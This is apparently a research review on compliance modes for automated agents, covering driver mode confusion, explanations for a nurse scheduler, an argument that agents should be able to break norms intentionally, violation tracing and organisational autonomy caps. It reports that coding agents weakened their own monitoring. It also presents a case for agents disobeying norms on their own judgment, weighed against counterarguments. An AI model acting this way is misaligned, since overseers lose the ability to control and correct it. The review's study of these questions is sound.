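| Tesla's driver assistance | During the trip | By traffic law, whatever the profile | Rolling stops, since the 2022 recall |
| Language models | At the next answer | Not reassessed, but earlier answers stay in the text | The provider's fixed rules, though the model can still break them |
| Coding agents | At the next action | Not reassessed, though some programs log each decision | Deny rules and fixed safety checks |

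The agents with the clearest norms are mostly the hardest to switch to a new setting. The logic-based planners keep each norm as a separate statement that anyone can read, but all except the mining simulation need a restart before a new setting takes effect. A Tesla driver can change the driving style in seconds, and a deployer can change a passage of text or a programmer a filter on actions just as quickly. But none of them can tell from the setting how the system will weigh a particular rule.

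The limits in the last column bind only the person who uses the setting. Someone else, such as the planner's programmer or the model's provider, can still lift them.

### Losing track of the mode

A setting is of little use to a controller who is wrong about its current position. Airline pilots met this problem decades ago, when autopilots gained many modes and began to change some of them without a command, for instance on reaching a target altitude. Drivers now face it too. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) takes its definition of mode awareness from the aviation researchers Sarter and Woods. A person with mode awareness knows which automation is active, how well it performs, and which tasks are still theirs. In mode confusion, the person acts as though the machine were in a different mode. The paper also applies the term to people who know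 the mode but misunderstand their own role in it.

In one study, 16 drivers took a Volvo with three modes on a highway in Gothenburg. In manual mode, the driver did everything. In Level 2, the car steered and kept its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. In Level 3, the driver could let go and do something else until the car signaled them to take over. A second driver, hidden in the back seat, did the driving in Level 3. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and the participants tried two dashboard displays. Beforehand, they heard an explanation of the modes similar to what a buyer would hear at a dealership.

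| What happened | Drivers | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 3 | 6 |
| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

Letting go of the wheel in Level 2 is the dangerous mistake, because nobody is then supervising the car properly. Some of these cases may not have been confusion about the mode. On two of the 11 occasions the drivers held their hands near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do, and others may have forgotten the instructions. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions inferring mode confusion from behaviour, since a driver can behave correctly without knowing the mode, or wrongly while knowing it. The three drivers who were unsure after Level 3 are better evidence of confusion, because they said so aloud. Two of them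 had expected the car to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it went to manual.

The confusion after Level 3 occurred only at the first request to take over, so practice probably helps. A better display might help less than hoped. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023), drivers in a simulator were more aware of the mode when the interface signalled the automation's limits through several senses, but the benefit depended on the situation. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier road study in which drivers missed an unintended deactivation despite both a sound and a visual signal. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi reports on what appears to be the same 16 drivers and concludes that their preconceptions about the automation were a major cause of misuse, whichever display they had. If that is right, misleading names such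 as APIA's "utilitarian" mode would do some harm before the controller started the agent.

Some car owners don't know which functions their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. They found that 17.1 percent believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent believed it lacked lane keeping. Owners who were right and confident tended to have used the function, seen clear feedback from the car or had the dealer explain it.

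Two of the mistakes in Gothenburg have close counterparts among the agents in the tables. Drivers cancelled Level 2 by pressing a pedal for some other purpose, and a Claude Code user can put a whole session into auto mode while answering a question about one command. Drivers who expected Level 2 to come back were wrong about which mode follows when another ends. An operator who loosens a search robot's compliance for ten minutes likewise needs to know whether the robot will then return to its previous mode or to the strictest one. None of the planners has a timed mode, so this behavior is undefined for all of them.

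More modes also mean more mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between two levels of automation than when they had only one. Meyer and Inclezan's design offers a controller thirty combinations, compared with two modes in Tummala and Inclezan's, but a combination adds no control if the controller can't predict what the robot will do in it. Up to a point, then, removing modes makes an agent more predictable and easier to steer.

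Unlike a driver, a mine controller is not sitting in the robot and may have minutes to think, which should reduce errors. But the controller would switch modes only in emergencies and so would get very little practice, and practice seemed to help the drivers. All of this assumes that the agent doesn't plan around the switch.

### Explanations built from penalties

If people can't watch every mode, they might still learn to predict an agent from its explanations. Merhout and Inclezan wrote a program that explains the decisions of their nurse scheduler. They start from a finding in the social sciences that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Their program therefore finds out what would have gone wrong with the alternative:

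1. The scheduler produces a schedule for the month.
2. The user fills in a question from a template, such as "Why was Zelda scheduled for the weekly day off on 3 February 2024?"
3. The program turns the question into a constraint that rules out what the scheduler did. Zelda may not have that day off.
4. The solver looks for the best schedule under this constraint.
5. The program collects the penalties in the new schedule and prints the English sentence that goes with each broken norm.

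Zelda wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, and 3 February was a Saturday. If she doesn't get that day off, the schedule incurs three penalty points for ignoring her preference, and the program gives this penalty as the reason.

In the other example, Howard has no preferences, and the user asks why he is not on the day shift on 8 February. The solver has to look for a schedule that fits him in without going against anyone else's preferences. It can't finish the search in a reasonable time, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the last schedule it found, in which a nurse called Yanni has to work a night instead of her preferred day shift. The program then prints that "all possible schedules would violate policies", with a note that other schedules might violate different policies. But a search that stopped early can't establish this. There might be a schedule that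 puts Howard on the day shift and violates no policies, in which case the explanation is false.

Another weakness of the published method is that it does not remove breaches that the original schedule also contains. If the hospital had so few nurses that every schedule understaffed some shift, that breach could appear as a reason for almost any decision.

Merhout and Inclezan showed the two explanations to 12 people. Nine said Zelda's explanation made sense straight away, two had to reread it and one did not think it made sense. Nine understood Howard's at once and three reread it. The participants were less satisfied with the amount of information. Three wanted more about Zelda and five wanted more about Howard. One wrote that the program should give all the reasons for the decision instead of the note at the end.

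These are encouraging first results, but the survey asked people whether they understood a decision after reading the reason for it. To find out whether explanations make an agent more predictable, researchers would have to show people several explanations and then ask what the agent will do in a new case. They would also have to change the mode halfway through, because people's expectations are most likely to be out of date then.

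A list of penalties also explains compliance better than it explains a breach. Tummala and Inclezan's emergency car drives past a "Do not enter" sign to save time, and the penalties in alternative plans would not show that reason. The general method can include such reasons, since Merhout and Inclezan illustrate it with a car that took a certain road because any other would have taken longer. For an agent with modes, the program would have to report the time as well as the penalties, and add that the controller had put time first. Otherwise a reader might expect the car to ignore the same sign tomorrow, even if the controller had changed its mode.

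### Who should decide to break a norm

Glaze and Inclezan let a human controller decide whether to loosen compliance. Meyer and Inclezan, however, added their "ignore" actions partly for future agents that would choose for themselves to go below the controller's threshold.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey, meaning to break a norm intentionally. Their main reason is that nobody can write rules for every situation except in a small, controlled environment, so responsible behaviour will sometimes require breaking a rule. They also worry that if designers make breaches impossible wherever software allows it, people will lose the ability to protest against a bad rule by breaking it, and the institution will lose a sign that the rule is bad.

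They distinguish four kinds of disobedience, which differ in whether the agent hides the breach, what reasons it offers and whether it expects a sanction:

| Kind | Example | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner and hopes nobody notices | Applies the sanction and checks whether its monitoring is good enough |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Records the breach, waives or reduces the sanction and keeps the norm |
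| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination | Applies the sanction and records the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to him | Applies the sanction and ignores the case when reviewing the norm |

The institution first works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. It grants a waiver only if the agent offers a justification that fits the evidence and the enforcement policy allows a waiver for that sort of breach. If there is no waiver, it checks for an honest excuse, which would make the breach unintentional, and then for signs of protest or trolling. It classifies any other breach as a direct violation.

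The agent, for its part, compares its options in pairs. For options a and b, it adds up the reasons for choosing a over b (the justifying weight, JW) and separately the force with which those reasons count against choosing b (the requiring weight, RW). Then:

- a is acceptable against b if JW(a over b) ≥ RW(b over a)
- a is required against b if RW(a over b) > JW(b over a)

In the example of the banned images, protesting over obeying has a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5, while obeying over protesting has a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obeying (3), and it is required because its requiring weight (5) is more than the justifying weight of obeying (4). If the agent gave one more point of justifying weight to keeping its account, obeying would have a justifying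 weight of 5, and protest would no longer be required. Somebody has to choose these weights, so an agent that decides for itself in this way still depends on an earlier human decision. A controller who could edit the weights would have something very like a compliance mode.

The best case for letting an agent disobey is another of their examples, a robot guide dog. Its user tells it to cross because the light is green, but the robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. The user can't see the car and there is no time to ask. If only the controller could authorise a breach, the robot would have to obey and the user would be killed.

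The argument against letting agents disobey is that they also misjudge. OpenAI's coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, and an agent with a general licence to disobey would have more room for such mistakes. One could try to separate the two cases with the rule Yang proposed for permissions, under which restrictions take effect at once and anything looser needs the owner's consent. The robot dog could then always refuse to cross, but the taxi with the sick passenger could not speed until a controller consented, which might be tolerable if the answer came within seconds. However, refusing is not always safe, because a robot that stops in the middle of the road when it distrusts an order may do more harm than one that obeys.

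Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested their system, and they assume that the institution never makes mistakes. They also don't discuss modes, so it is unclear how a breach would be treated if a controller's setting had allowed it.

That depends first on what the setting changes. If it lifts the norm itself, as the mining robot's Normal mode and a deployer's edits can, there is no breach to classify. But an emergency mode that only prioritizes saving time over avoiding penalties leaves the norms in place, so the car that passes the "Do not enter" sign breaks one.

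The nearest category is the justified exception, in which the breach stays on record and the norm remains in force. The controller's choice of emergency mode explains why the car broke the rule, but it doesn't show that the breach was warranted. On one street in the same example, the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 45, although by the planner's own figures 65 mph would have taken no longer. The emergency may justify passing the sign, but it can't justify the extra 20 mph. The institution would waive the first breach and treat the second as a direct violation, even though the car was in the same mode throughout and hid nothing.

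The controller may also have no right to grant the licence. A hospital might be able to authorise its ambulances to ignore certain signs, but a Tesla driver has no authority over the speed limit, so selecting a faster profile would not count as grounds for a waiver. An agent can therefore learn from its mode which breaches its controller will accept, but only the institution behind the norm can excuse them.

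### Tracing a violation to a person

When a licensed violation does harm, the cause may lie with the person who wrote the norm, the controller who chose the mode or the program that carried it out. To tell which, an investigator could change one thing and run the agent again, as Merhout and Inclezan do to produce their explanations.

| Question | What to change in the rerun | What the record must contain |
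|---|---|---|
| Would a better norm have prevented it? | The norm or its penalty | The exact norms in force, their version and their author |
| Did the controller's setting make the difference? | The mode | The mode at each step, who selected it and when, and what the controller could see |
| Did the program do more than the mode called for? | The action, with the mode unchanged | The agent's observations, the plans it compared and their scores |

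The emergency car, for example, breaks no norms in non-emergency mode, so it passed the sign because of the controller's choice. In emergency mode, it would lose no time by driving at 65 mph instead of 85, so the extra speed comes from the program, not the mode. The programmer and the norm-writer could each have prevented that extra speed.

Rerunning a case can show what caused the outcome, but not who is to blame. A controller who selected emergency mode for a dying patient caused the car to pass the sign, but may have been right to do so. Blame also depends on what the controller could have known, so the record should include what was on the screen. An approval from someone worn out by prompts is weak evidence of what that person meant to allow. A user's choice also does not always clear the manufacturer of blame, as the rolling-stop recall showed.

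None of the designs keeps all of this. Slavkovik and colleagues record an identifier, the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence, an account of what happened and any argument the agent offers. The mode could go under "context", but their record has no separate field for it or for the person who chose it. Glaze and Inclezan's agent stores its mode at every step, but not why the controller switched. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about each incident also left out the driving profile.

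Reruns also work much better for some agents than for others. Rerunning a planner that always finds the single best plan gives a clear answer. A language model may answer differently each time, so an investigator would need many runs under each version of the rules and could only compare how often the breach occurred. Nobody can exactly recreate the traffic around a car on a public road, so the investigator would depend on the manufacturer's simulator.

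For present systems, holding the agent responsible means holding whoever built or deployed it responsible. Slavkovik and colleagues treat the agent as answerable to the institution, but their example of a sanction involves the manufacturer. When a household robot ignores its owner's request for a third beer and goes off to charge its battery, the sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement.

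### Organisational caps on autonomy

An organisation can also limit in advance how much anyone may leave to an agent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, does this. They compare it to how firms treat staff, who may need a manager's signature even for work they are able to do alone. They therefore rate what an agent can do (C1 to C5) separately from what it is allowed to do (A1 to A5).

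| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out the task, calling the agent as a tool | Single tasks on request | An error that the caller can correct |
| A2 | Decide and act | Give advice | Bad advice that leads to a bad decision |
| A3 | Supervise | Multi-step work, if people approve the actions or can reverse or mitigate them | An unwanted action |
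| A4 | Set goals and constraints | Open-ended work without approval of each step | A mistake in the goals or the design |
| A5 | Set policies | Run an operation on delegated authority | A gap in governance |

An agent's capability sets the highest level it could have. If reviewers find the risk at that level unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

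One of the two systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because a bad repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company allows it only to advise, since nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Because reversibility matters more here than skill, an agent that commits code to a repository can have more freedom than a less capable one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

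The level in the table's last column affects who might be responsible for an action. At A3, a supervisor could have stopped it. At A4, nobody was watching each step, so the question of responsibility shifts to whoever set the goals, and at A5 to the organisation that handed over the authority. The data-repair system passes the user's identity to every tool it calls and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter, which would let an investigator identify the user behind an action.

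Zheng and colleagues say that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no figures on errors or incidents before and after. The deployments do show that a company can restrict an agent to less than it is technically able to do, and later loosen or tighten that restriction without reassessing the agent's abilities.

These levels cap how far an agent acts alone, which is separate from how strictly it complies. An A2 adviser could recommend skipping a safety check, and an A4 agent could follow every rule it has. An organisation that lets staff loosen an agent's compliance would therefore also need to limit how loose a mode each person may select. Claude Code administrators can already set a simple limit of this kind by disabling auto mode for everyone. With a rescue robot, an operator might be allowed to switch from Safe to Normal, while only the incident commander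 could select Risky.
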